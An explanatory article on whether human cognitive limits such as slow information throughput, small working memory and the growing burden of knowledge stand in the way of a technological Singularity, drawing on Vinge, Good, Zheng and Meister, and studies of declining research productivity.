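# Are Human Cognitive Limits a Barrier to a Technological Singularity?

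## What does it mean to say that human cognitive limits stand in the way of a Singularity?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that unaided people can no longer follow or predict it. Some writers expect it to come from minds better than human ones, some from self-reinforcing growth, and many from both. Most of the literature is about when the Singularity might come and whether people would be better or worse off afterwards. A smaller part is about whether people can reach it at all. People read a few hundred words a minute, type more slowly than they read, keep a handful of items in mind at once, get tired, and have perhaps forty good working years. If research must continue to depend on people with these limits, it is at least odd to expect progress to speed up without end.

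### Three meanings of the word

In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the line in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* and added that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, only faster. Vinge used the word differently, and others have since given it further meanings. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI theory, sorted these meanings into three schools: the intelligence explosion, the event horizon and accelerating change. Human cognitive limits play a different part in each school.

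An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines that can improve machine intelligence produce ever better improvers, at growing speed. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and people would fall far behind. People would only have to build the first ultraintelligent machine, though Good thought they would need to understand more about the brain, or about thought, or both, to do so. Because machines would design all the later machines, human limits could delay or block the explosion only at its start.

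Vinge's Singularity is an event horizon, a point past which people can't see, by analogy with the edge of a black hole. In a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, which *AI and the doomsday scenario* quotes, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". In its strong form, the thesis rules out any prediction of what follows. Yudkowsky explains that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, one would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level. Human limits are part of this definition, because if people could think as well as their successors, there would be no Singularity in this sense.

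Accelerating change is the school of thought associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technology helps create better technology, so progress speeds up. Its strong claim is that this growth follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions, including AI, will arrive. Human limits could slow that growth if some step in research can't go faster than a person thinks. Kurzweil knows that brains are slow, and his forecast includes a remedy. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his expectation that people will merge with AI by 2045.

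Yudkowsky complained that people combine the three ideas even though their strong claims contradict one another. Extending a smooth curve to 2099 conflicts with the horizon claim, that nobody can predict past a certain point, and with the explosion claim, that progress will leave the old curve as soon as better minds take over. Combining the ideas also undermines arguments about human limits. Showing that unaided people will soon be unable to keep up with technology may raise a problem for Kurzweil's curve, but it confirms part of what Vinge said.

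### Vinge's four routes

Vinge did not think the better minds had to be machines built from scratch. He listed four ways in which they might arise:

1. Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity.
3. Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman.
4. Biology provides ways to improve the natural human intellect.

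Only the first leaves people out. He called the next two intelligence amplification and thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on a working mind should be easier than finding out what a mind is and then making one. He guessed that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) added that amplification might let researchers keep up as events neared the runaway. He also called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If he was right about that, research has long been able to go beyond the limits of one brain.

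Vinge also distinguished two grades of superhuman mind. "Weak" superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind running faster, while "strong" superhumanity is a mind different in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would produce any human insight. On this view, a person who could read and type a thousand times faster would be superhuman only in the weak sense. The dog example is therefore a challenge to the claim that slow reading and typing explain the absence of a Singularity.

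### Bits, throughput, working memory and chunks

Arguments about human limits use a few technical terms. A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among 256 equally likely options takes eight bits, because halving 256 eight times leaves one. When the options are not equally likely, the answer carries less information on average. The letter after "q" in an English word is nearly always "u", so a reader learns almost nothing from seeing it.

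Throughput is the rate, in bits per second, at which a person takes in or puts out information that matters to the task. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate human throughput at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather at least a gigabit of raw signal per second, a hundred million times as much.

Working memory is the few items a person can keep in mind and work on at once. What counts as an item depends on learning. The digits 106617891945 are twelve items to someone who sees only digits, but three to someone who recognises the dates of the Norman Conquest, the French Revolution and the end of the Second World War. Psychologists call such a group a chunk, which memory treats as one item because the person has learned it as a unit. So a figure like "seven items" doesn't limit how much a person can think about unless we also specify how large an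 item can be.

Low throughput slows a thinker down, whereas a small working memory might make some problems impossible to solve. A slow channel can carry any finite message given enough time. But if a problem has thirty parts that a thinker must consider together, and that nobody can group into chunks or usefully write down, more time won't help. Whether real scientific problems are like this is a separate question, but an argument for a hard limit has to be based on such problems or on the length of a human life, because low throughput alone isn't enough to establish one.

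### The argument from slow minds

*The final battle for the Singularity*, a Russian essay, makes the case most explicitly. Its figure of 4.54 billion internet users suggests that it was written around 2020. The essayist is disappointed that futurists keep promising a Singularity within a couple of decades, while strong AI has not appeared and new technologies arrive rather slowly. He attributes this to the human brain becoming the bottleneck.

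The essayist credits the brain with about 100 billion neurons, a petabyte of memory and a power draw of only 25 watts, and says the eyes take in images at a resolution no ordinary camera matches. But he describes this capacity as "locked in the skull". An average reader gets through 200 to 250 words of English a minute, which he converts to 200 bits per second, slower than an early modem. John F. Kennedy, who could reportedly read 1,200 words a minute, would reach 800 bits per second. Listening is no faster than reading, and typing 200 characters a minute comes to 27 bits per second. Short-term memory holds about seven objects. Evolution fitted the brain for spotting predators and finding food on the savannah. Abstract thought came late, and the brain handles it badly, much as the human skeleton handles walking upright.

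These conversions count every character as eight bits. Because text is predictable, each character carries far less information than that, so the true throughput is lower, which helps the essayist's case.

People also tire, procrastinate, sleep, fall ill and age. The essayist puts the peak years at 20 to 40, after which family matters absorb most people and science no longer interests them. He also writes that there are 130 million books in the world and that nobody can read even a hundredth of a percent of them. That fraction is 13,000 books, or five a week for fifty years, so he is right about nearly everyone. Because nobody can survey what others know, people duplicate one another's work without realising it. Computers store the material but, in his view, can't do anything meaningful with it, since nearly all of it is text, sound and pictures made for human senses. This is the most outdated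 part of the essay, because language models now routinely summarise, translate and search such material.

His last reason is that the problems themselves are becoming more complex. Lone geniuses no longer make discoveries in home laboratories; physicists need the Large Hadron Collider, and biologists study cells of about 100 trillion atoms. He gives two simulations as examples. In 2005 a team at Los Alamos ran 768 processors for 260 days to simulate two nanoseconds of a ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery. In 2011 Chinese scientists simulated an H1N1 virus at 770 picoseconds a day.

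The essayist offers these as signs of how hard biology is, but his own numbers also show how fast the tools improved. The ribosome simulation covered about 7.7 picoseconds a day, and the later machine, six years on, covered a hundred times as much simulated time per day. The two systems differ too much for the exact ratio to mean much, but it gives little reason to think that the problems are growing faster than our ability to solve them. The essayist partly concedes this. He expects computers to simulate a bacterium and eventually a whole brain, but he thinks the difficulty will lie in understanding the results, because machines will process enormous quantities of data with no understanding and the people who are supposed to understand will be no cleverer than before.

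He concludes only that the Singularity will probably not arise by itself from growing computer power, and that people must make some dedicated effort to bring it about, though he declines to say what effort. Despite the talk of a bottleneck, he never claims that a Singularity is impossible.

### Five assumptions

To get from slow reading to no Singularity, the argument needs five assumptions, some of which the essayist states and some of which he leaves unspoken:

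1. A person's capacity is small and fixed.
2. The necessary work must pass through individual minds.
3. Problems get harder faster than effort grows.
4. Tools and organisation cannot make up the difference.
5. No machine takes over the human steps.

Suppose all five assumptions are true. The speed of progress is the amount of research effort multiplied by research productivity, the progress that each unit of effort yields. If nothing can raise what one person contributes (assumptions 1, 2, 4 and 5), effort grows only as fast as the number of researchers. If productivity falls faster than the number of researchers grows (assumption 3), progress slows down for as long as the assumptions hold, whereas a Singularity requires it to speed up.

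Progress that keeps slowing may still reach a given goal, depending on how it slows. If each generation makes half as much progress as the one before, all future generations together will add only as much as the present one, and any goal further off than that will never be reached. But if the second generation makes half as much progress as the first, the third a third as much as the first, the fourth a quarter, and so on, total progress has no ceiling. Any fixed goal will eventually come within reach, including the first better-than-human machine, and assumption 5 will become false when someone builds it. That could take a very long time, since reaching ten times the first generation's progress on this second schedule takes more than 12,000 generations. The essay contains no evidence about which schedule is closer to the truth, or whether progress is slowing at all.

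The argument is also fragile, because its conclusion changes if any one of the five points fails. If medicine or electronics can raise cognitive capacity, the limits become the first thing to fix on the way to a Singularity. If people can divide the work so that no single mind has to hold all of it, progress is limited by the number of people and how well they coordinate, as the essayist's own example of the Large Hadron Collider suggests. If problems are not getting harder faster than effort grows, slow brains limit the speed of progress but do not stop it. Science has sped up a good deal since 1700, when brains were just as slow. If tools do make up the difference, the capacity that matters is that of the scaffolded brain, meaning a brain together with the writing, instruments, computers and colleagues it relies on.

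Assumption 5 matters most, as Vinge recognized in 1993. He wrote that the Singularity might not happen if brains turned out to be vastly more powerful computers than people believed, or if machine thought were impossible. Nobody could then automate the design work that better hardware requires, so hardware would level off. The world would have a golden age of very powerful equipment and then "an end of progress". If human-level AI arrives, meaning a machine that does intellectual work about as well as a capable person, the brain's limits matter until then, and afterwards only where people remain involved in the work.

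### Impossible, conditional, or slow

Writers who invoke human cognitive limits reach three different conclusions, often without saying which. One is that the limits are an absolute barrier, which rules out a Singularity however much time or effort people spend. Another is that people must enhance their own brains before a Singularity can happen. The third is that the limits slow progress toward a Singularity but don't prevent it.

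Open claims of an absolute barrier are rare, but *Суперинтеллект и технологическая сингулярность* ("Superintelligence and the Technological Singularity"), a Russian preprint, makes one. It accepts that AI can and will become more powerful than people, but denies that AI's development can become independent of them. It argues that directed development needs somebody to ask a question, judge the answer and choose the next goal, and that for AI this must be a human with a finite mind. A person can check that a device works without knowing how, but must be able to interpret the result to choose the next goal. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is opaque inside, but its output is a structure that biologists can test, so they can then ask for a protein that binds to a given virus. Once AI's products no longer fit any human frame of reference, nobody can pose the next question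 and development stops. According to the preprint, a second AI that explains the first doesn't help, because its explanations need interpreting too.

If that last step were right, ministers who rely on scientific advisers couldn't set goals for research they don't understand, but governments manage to do this. The premise that only people can supply the next goal is a more serious problem. The preprint defends it by arguing that a system with a fixed objective has no grounds for preferring a new framework to an old one, whereas a scientist feels a contradiction as a problem. That may describe some systems, but it doesn't show that a machine could never do what the scientist does. The barrier is in effect a stronger version of assumption 5. The preprint's empirical support is the lack of any visible trace of alien superintelligence, which we would also expect if civilisations were very rare.

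The enhancement-first claim appears in TechTalks' *How to prepare our minds for the information singularity* (2022). The article, written by a doctor, argues that time management and brain training are useless against the growing flow of information because the obstacle is physiological, and concludes that people must link their brains to computers. Its "information singularity" is an overload of information, not the arrival of better minds. Vinge made a similar but weaker claim that amplifying people was probably easier than building AI, but he never claimed that it had to come first.

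The view that brains must be enhanced before a Singularity can happen depends on enhancement being possible. If it isn't, the barrier is absolute. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the speed limit on conscious thought. If he is right, that is a problem for the enhancement-first view. But he added that nobody really knows why the limit exists, so his claim is an expert's hunch, not proof.

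The rate-limit claim is the easiest to support, and a low figure for throughput is direct evidence for it. Some people who build AI have recently adopted it. *You're typing too slowly* reports the view at OpenAI that humans are the main bottleneck on the path to artificial general intelligence. The product lead for Codex, the company's coding tool, named typing speed as a key barrier. The essayist also complained about typing speed, but he worried that machines could not understand what people had written. People at OpenAI worry instead that humans can't keep up with the speed at which machines already work, a concern that could arise only in a laboratory where assumption 5 has begun to fail.

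## How fast can a person take in, hold and put out information?

Typing speed can be measured in words per minute, but that unit can't be used to compare typing with memorising a pack of cards or solving a Rubik's cube. Researchers therefore convert each performance into bits per second. The conversion involves several choices, one of which can change the result by a factor of eight.

### From keystrokes to bits

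Suppose an observer watches a person for one second. How much the observer learns depends on how many different things the person might have done and how likely each of them was. If the person is asleep, the observer could have predicted nearly everything and learns almost nothing. Entropy puts a number on this:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

p(a) is the probability of action a, and the sum runs over all possible actions. The entropy is 10 bits if there are 1,024 equally likely actions, and lower if there are fewer actions or if some are much more likely than others.

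The formula leaves open what counts as a different action. An observer who measures finger movements to the micron will find many more distinct actions than one who measures to the centimetre, and so a higher entropy for exactly the same behaviour. Zheng and Meister get round this by giving the person a task. For a typist copying a manuscript, pressing A and pressing B are different actions, but striking A in 91 milliseconds or in 92 is the same action. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) treats a slightly harder keystroke, or a blink between two keystrokes, in the same way. Neither changes the text, so neither adds to the rate. Throughput is then the entropy minus the noise:

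I = H(A) − H(A|C)

C is the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. H(A|C) is the remaining uncertainty about the next action for someone who knows the context. It is zero for a typist who makes no mistakes, because the manuscript determines every keystroke.

An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second, and an English word has about five characters. That makes ten keystrokes a second. A keyboard with fifty keys would seem to allow 5.6 bits per keystroke, but English is far too predictable for that. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English text carries only about one bit per character. So the sum is:

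2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Copying random letters, which carry more bits each, apparently wouldn't let a typist beat this figure by much, because typists slow down drastically when the text is random. They rely on the predictability of English as much as readers do.

*The final battle for the Singularity* gives much higher figures, 200 bits per second for reading and 27 for typing, because it counts eight bits per character, the space a computer file uses to store each one. At one bit per character, the reading rate is 25 bits per second and the typing rate is 3.3. Kennedy's reading rate falls from 800 bits per second to 100, and even that assumes he understood everything he read. Zheng and Meister note that people who skim at 700 words a minute lose comprehension.

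### Twelve tasks and their rates

Zheng and Meister collected estimates for twelve activities, from laboratory experiments of the 1950s to recent e-sports records.

| Activity | What the person chooses or identifies | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Reacting to lamps | Which of two to ten lamps has lit up | about 5 |
| Tetris, top players | Where each piece goes | about 7 |
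| Typing English | The next character | 10 |
| StarCraft, professionals | The next command | 10 |
| Moving the arm between targets | Where the movement ends | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | One of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | Words at 160 a minute | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | One of about 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | The next character | 28–45 |
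| Recognising objects | Things in a picture shown for half a second | 30–50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | The next syllable | 39 |

The cube and the cards help separate taking information in from putting it out. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies the cube and then solves it without looking. Tommy Cherry's record solve took 12.78 seconds, of which he spent about 5.5 looking and the rest turning. If the hands were the bottleneck, looking should have taken much less time than turning. Remembering doesn't seem to be the bottleneck either. Card memorisers must remember the order of a pack until five minutes after they first see it, yet they take in information faster than Cherry did. A better keyboard would therefore help a slow typist, but it wouldn't take anyone far beyond these rates.

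Some entries contain slips. The Tetris figure assumes that a player chooses among 36 placements three or four times a second. If all placements are equally likely, each choice carries 5.2 bits, so the rate should be 16 to 21 bits per second, not 7. The table lists StarCraft at 10, but the appendix gives 16.7, based on a thousand actions a minute. In the object-recognition study, people saw sixteen drawings for half a second and most could name two. Zheng and Meister write that each name carries 20 bits, but picking one noun out of a thousand carries only 10. Their figure of 40 bits per second is still right, because most people named two drawings. However, it describes a half-second burst, and nobody showed that people could keep it up.

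A larger uncertainty comes from the method. Listening and speaking both involve ordinary speech, but the estimate is 13 bits per second for listening and 39 for speaking. The lower figure comes from counting one bit per letter. The higher one comes from a study that multiplied the information in each syllable by the number of syllables per second, which left in much of the redundancy between words. Two reasonable ways of counting therefore differ by a factor of three on nearly the same activity. Zheng and Meister trust many of their numbers only to within a factor of two.

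A safer estimate is that people handle between 5 and 50 bits per second. Angle reads the evidence this way in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, though he has a commercial interest in the question because he heads a company that makes brain implants. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, which is not in Zheng and Meister's collection, reports a rate at the low end, 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second, for people clicking on targets with an ordinary mouse. The difference between 5 and 50 hardly matters for the argument about a Singularity, because a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second is two million times faster than even the higher figure.

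### A gigabit at the eye, four gigabytes in a lifetime

The senses work at a very different rate. A cone, one of the cells in the retina that respond to colour and detail, can signal about 100 distinguishable levels of light and change its signal about twenty times a second, which gives it a capacity of about 270 bits per second. One eye has six million cones, which together can carry 1.6 gigabits per second. The optic nerve has a million fibres and carries at most 100 megabits per second, so the eye discards more than nine tenths of the signal before it reaches the brain.

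The hundred-million-fold gap between the senses and behaviour comes partly from comparing a raw capacity with a filtered result, though this can hardly account for all of it. The sensory figure, a gigabit per second, is what the cones could carry if the light on each of them varied independently. In a real scene neighbouring points look much alike, so the cones carry much of the same information. The behavioural figure leaves out everything that makes no difference to the task.

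Zheng and Meister consider several versions of the idea that much more information enters the brain than people can report. People with photographic memories ought to win every memory contest, but the champions stay near 10 bits per second. The feeling that a whole scene is sharp and colourful is an illusion, since people who fix their eyes on one letter of a page can't read the letters some distance away. The more serious possibility is that people learn from their surroundings without noticing. In one well-known experiment, kittens grew up seeing only stripes within about 20 degrees of vertical, and this rewired part of their visual cortex. Narrowing the range of angles from 180 degrees to 40 conveys log₂(180/40), or about two bits, over an entire upbringing.

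The kitten calculation shows that one kind of unconscious learning involves very little information. It doesn't cover other things people learn without trying, such as the faces of several thousand people or how to ride a bicycle. Zheng and Meister concede that information could conceivably bypass conscious perception, but they know of no convincing proposal for how.

If a person can take in only 10 bits per second, there is a limit on what they can learn in a lifetime. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so even someone who never slept would take in at most 32 billion bits, or slightly under 4 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. The brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses could in principle store about 50 terabytes, ten thousand times as much. On these numbers, experience could never fill most of the capacity that the Russian essayist complained can't get out of the skull.

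The limit also allows a rough check of his claim about books. At one bit per character, a book of 500,000 characters holds half a million bits, so a person reading nonstop for a century at 10 bits per second would get through about 60,000 books. At the top reading rate of 45 bits per second, the total would be about 280,000, or about 0.2% of the world's 130 million books.

### Four chunks or seven

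Reasoning also requires keeping several things in mind at once. The essayist's "about seven objects" goes back to a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* (Uittenhove and Vergauwe, 2019) illustrates Miller's number with the digits 9 1 7 0 3 1 2. The psychologist Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four chunks. The limit varies with the material. People can repeat about eight digits or six words, but remember only four or five colours and no more than one or two shaded cubes.

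Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the true number is nearer four or seven. Much of the evidence for four comes from a test in which coloured squares flash up briefly, disappear and return, and the person has to say whether one marked square has changed colour. Someone who remembers k of the N squares will be right about those and will have to guess about the rest. From this it follows that

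k = N × (h + c − 1)

where h is the share of changes the person notices and c is the share of unchanged squares that they correctly call unchanged. A person who sees eight squares and is right three quarters of the time on both counts is holding 8 × 0.5 = 4 of them. Evidence for a number nearer seven comes from tests in which people first learn a set of responses, such as pressing one key for red and another for a square, and then see figures that call for several responses together.

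Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, gave the same people both kinds of test. The estimate from the squares test rose when the squares stayed up for five seconds instead of about an eighth of a second, probably because people had time to group or rename what they saw. With the shorter display, the two tests differed by only one unit. Morra and colleagues suggest that people doing the squares test use this unit to hold the procedure in mind. If so, the dispute over whether capacity is four or seven is partly about whether to count the instructions a person is following as well as the items they are remembering.

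Capacity also depends on the size of the chunks. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) studied how people form new chunks on the spot. In the first experiment, 61 people saw sequences of colours, typographical symbols, positions in a grid and simple shapes. Each item appeared for a quarter of a second, with a 1.5-second pause between sets. Afterwards people rebuilt each set in order, choosing from eight options per type. The first set always had three items, but the amount that came after it varied. The averages below are corrected for lucky guesses.

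| What people had to remember | Recalled from the first set | Recalled from the other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Three items | 2.60 of 3 | – |
| Three, then one | 2.44 of 3 | 0.82 of 1 |
| Three, then three of another type | 2.24 of 3 | 1.62 of 3 |
| Three, then three single items | 2.08 of 3 | 2.04 of 3 |
| Four sets of three | 1.54 of 3 | 3.07 of 9 |

With twelve items to remember, people lost about one item from the first set and gained three from the others. If memory had a fixed number of places and each item took one, people would have lost one item for every item they gained. Across all the conditions, they gained about 2.8 items for each one they lost. (The paper gives 1.77 in one passage and 2.77 in another, and its averages fit the larger figure.) Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan explain this by proposing that the limited part of memory holds pointers, a little like entries in an index.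 One pointer can lead to a single colour or to three colours that the person has just linked together.

The advantage became much smaller when the experimenters removed the pauses. When they also mixed up the order so that items from the same set no longer came one after another, the exchange fell to roughly one for one. Chunking therefore requires time and some visible order in the material. Even under the best conditions, the total was only 4.6 items out of twelve.

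Long practice can achieve much more. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan mention a man who trained for a year and raised the number of digits he could repeat to about 80. He did it by arranging groups of digits he already knew into larger groups. Experts in any field do something similar when they treat a whole theorem or a standard circuit as one thing. This weakens the case for working memory as an absolute barrier, because someone who has learned the right groupings may need to hold only four things in mind for a problem with thirty parts. But people have to learn the groupings at the same slow rate as they take in everything else, which may take years. Chunking thus turns much of the limit on memory into a limit on speed, at least where good groupings exist. Writing also helps, because people can keep some of the parts on paper.

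How much a person can hold in working memory may depend on how fast they can search it. In experiments that began in the 1960s, people memorised a short list and then said whether a given item was on it. Each extra item on the list slowed them down by about 40 milliseconds. A later comparison of several kinds of material found that people could remember more of the material they searched faster. They could hold 7.7 digits, searched at 33.4 milliseconds each, but only 3.4 nonsense syllables, searched at 73 milliseconds each. In both cases, searching all the items would take about a quarter of a second, as if memory could hold only what can be searched in that time. If this were a general law, a brain that ran faster would also hold more. But a later review found that people search digits, letters and words at almost the same speed while remembering different numbers of them. Uittenhove and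 Vergauwe tested the idea with both verbal and visual material and found no evidence for a general law, although oddities in their speed measurements kept them from ruling it out.

### One decision at a time

People find it hard to make up for slow thinking by doing several things at once, and a standard experiment shows why. A person presses a key when a tone sounds and names a letter when one appears. If the two signals are a second apart, both responses are prompt. If the letter follows the tone very closely, the person names it late, and the shorter the gap, the longer the delay. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

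The usual explanation divides each task into perceiving the signal, choosing a response and carrying it out. Perceiving and moving can overlap with any stage of another task, but a person can choose only one response at a time, so the second task may have to wait. Suppose perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 150 and moving 100, for a total of 350 when a task is done alone. The tone sounds at time zero and the letter appears 50 milliseconds later. The person has recognised the letter by 150, but is still choosing the response to the tone until 250. They then choose a response to the letter and finish saying it at 500. That is 450 milliseconds after the letter appeared, 100 more than if they had done the task alone, because they spent 100 milliseconds waiting to choose. If the letter appeared at least 150 milliseconds after the tone, there would be no wait.

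*Artificial Stupidity* lists this delay as one of three basic bottlenecks in the brain, along with the small capacity of visual short-term memory and the attentional blink, a brief failure to notice a second target soon after a first. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly affects a researcher's work. The restriction matters more if it applies to long trains of thought, as Zheng and Meister argue it does. Even chess grandmasters examine lines of play one at a time, though they would gain a great deal from following many at once. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand parallel thoughts, each at 10 bits per second, would make the gap between senses and behaviour less striking. A person who could think this way would also have something like the output of a large laboratory.

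A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to explain the limit of 10 bits per second. In one realistic simulation, 2,000 neurons were enough to make simple decisions much as monkeys do. A fruit fly flies, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough to run 5,000 flies. Zheng and Meister think the cause may lie in evolution. The first nervous systems steered a body towards food, and a body can only go one way at a time, so making several decisions at once had no use. This is a guess about the limit's origin and doesn't identify the mechanism, so we can't infer from it how hard the limit would be to remove. Zheng and Meister still expect someone with a brain implant to communicate at 10 bits per second.

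### What the rate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the count omits a great deal of what the nervous system does. He told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". As a rough calculation, if we divide the body's joints into 14 groups, give each group ten possible positions and update them ten times a second, describing the body's position takes about 465 bits per second. The true figure must be lower, because this treats every combination of positions as equally likely, and in real bodies some are far more likely than others. Still, the estimate makes Sauerbrei's point plausible, and a runner on rough ground may well be using far more information than a typist.

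This is a good objection to the claim that everything a person does runs at 10 bits per second. It weakens the argument about the Singularity less, because research depends on reading, writing, talking and deliberate thought rather than on the sense of balance. Sauerbrei agrees with Zheng and Meister about conscious tasks, and called their argument "pretty airtight".

A more serious problem for drawing conclusions about science is that bits don't measure the value of a thought or the work that went into it. Someone who copies out a new proof produces as many bits as the mathematician who wrote it, and does so faster. A grandmaster who considers a move for twenty minutes chooses among perhaps thirty legal moves, which is worth at most five bits. That is about 0.004 bits per second, over two thousand times slower than a typist, but it doesn't mean the typist is thinking harder. The answer to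 whether a 300-digit number is prime carries at most one bit, however much calculation it takes.

Throughput therefore measures what goes into and comes out of a mind, but little of the work in between. Zheng and Meister also apply it to thinking. Their example is the game of Twenty Questions, in which a person picks one of about a million possible things within a few seconds. That is about 20 bits, so the rate is again 10 bits per second or less. But this too counts only the result, which is the thing the person picked. Their argument from chess that thought proceeds one line at a time is stronger, but it doesn't give a number of bits.

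The numbers support a limit on how fast a single brain can process information. One person can take in only a few gigabytes in a lifetime, so nobody can master more than a small fraction of what others have written, and a faster keyboard wouldn't change that. But the numbers don't show that any particular discovery is beyond one person, because nobody has measured how much information a discovery requires or how many chunks someone must hold in mind at once to make it.

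We can conclude even less from these rates about what a civilisation can do. Ten million people working at 10 bits per second have a combined throughput of 100 megabits per second, about that of a decent home internet connection. This total is useful only if they are doing different things and can learn what they need from one another, and that learning draws on the same throughput. Telling a colleague one percent of what a person takes in over a lifetime would take about nine months of talking day and night at 13 bits per second, the rate of a clear lecture. However, a million people could listen to the same lecture without the speaker having to talk any longer.

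## Are these limits already slowing discovery?

A newcomer to a field has to learn much of what others have found before adding to it. People learn slowly and findings keep accumulating, so this preparation should take longer with each generation. Economists call this growing requirement the burden of knowledge. If the burden is large enough to matter, inventors' careers should already differ from their predecessors', and each researcher should be achieving less.

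### A longer climb to the frontier

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that as knowledge accumulates, inventors have more to learn before they can add to it. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues who know the rest. The microprocessor came from this kind of teamwork. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip design, so they needed Federico Faggin.

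Jones looked for both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents don't give inventors' ages, so he looked up 224,152 inventors on a website of public birth records and found a unique match for about 56,000. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among inventors who first patented something between ages 25 and 35, the average age at that first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields from one patent to the next. Teams grew in all 36 technical fields he examined, and the other two trends appeared in most of them. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he adds that innovators don't make up for a later start by being more productive after early middle age, so their productive years are shrinking.

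The delay is real but modest. It grows by 0.66 years per decade, or 6.6 years per century, which is about a sixth of a forty-year career. At that rate, study would take up the whole career after six centuries. The true trend may be steeper, because the sample excludes anyone who first patents at 36 or later. Jones also points out that the inventors whose ages he found were not a random sample.

These trends could have other causes. Cheap communication makes teams easier to run, and employers may demand longer degrees for reasons unrelated to the frontier of knowledge. Jones therefore also compared fields at a single point in time. He estimated how much knowledge lies behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their lone inventors switched fields less. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors,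 compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

But inventors in deep fields didn't start later. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 fields, whereas a simple version of the theory would predict a higher age in deeper fields. Jones suggests that a field requiring extra years of study for no extra income would lose recruits, so people in deep fields study for as long as everyone else and specialise more. That is plausible, but he built the model to explain these facts, so they aren't an independent test of it.

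### More researchers for the same growth

If each researcher has less time and a narrower view, research productivity should fall. Bloom, Charles Jones (a different economist from the other Jones) and colleagues measured it for the whole US economy and for particular technologies in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They divided the growth rate of technology by the number of researchers. For the whole economy, they measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and equipment doesn't explain. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and similar work by the pay of highly educated workers.

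Since the 1930s, US research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time just to keep growth steady.

The argument from slow minds assumes that problems get harder faster than effort grows, and these figures can be used to check that. Effort multiplied by productivity fell to 23/41, or 0.56, of its 1930s level, so technology grew a little over half as fast at the end of the period as in the 1930s. On this measure the assumption was narrowly true for the whole period, but not between the 1980s and the 2000s, when effort rose and productivity fell by the same factor of 1.7. More researchers have roughly made up for lower productivity, and growth has neither stopped nor sharply accelerated.

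| Area | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, two estimates | 1969–2009 | −9.9%, −6.2% | 7, 11 | 7.2, 4.5 |
| Cotton yields, two estimates | 1969–2009 | −3.4%, +1.3% | 21, rising | 2.5, −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | – |
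| Cancer, effort counted in publications | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | 116 | – |
| Cancer, effort counted in trials | 1975–2006 | −5.7% | 12 | – |
| Firms' sales | three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

The best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry hired so many researchers and improved chips so fast, not because ideas were running out unusually fast. The last column shows this with β, the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1% that the technology improves. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by 7%, which gives a β of 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by 5% a year for only 1.5% of improvement, which gives a much higher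 β.

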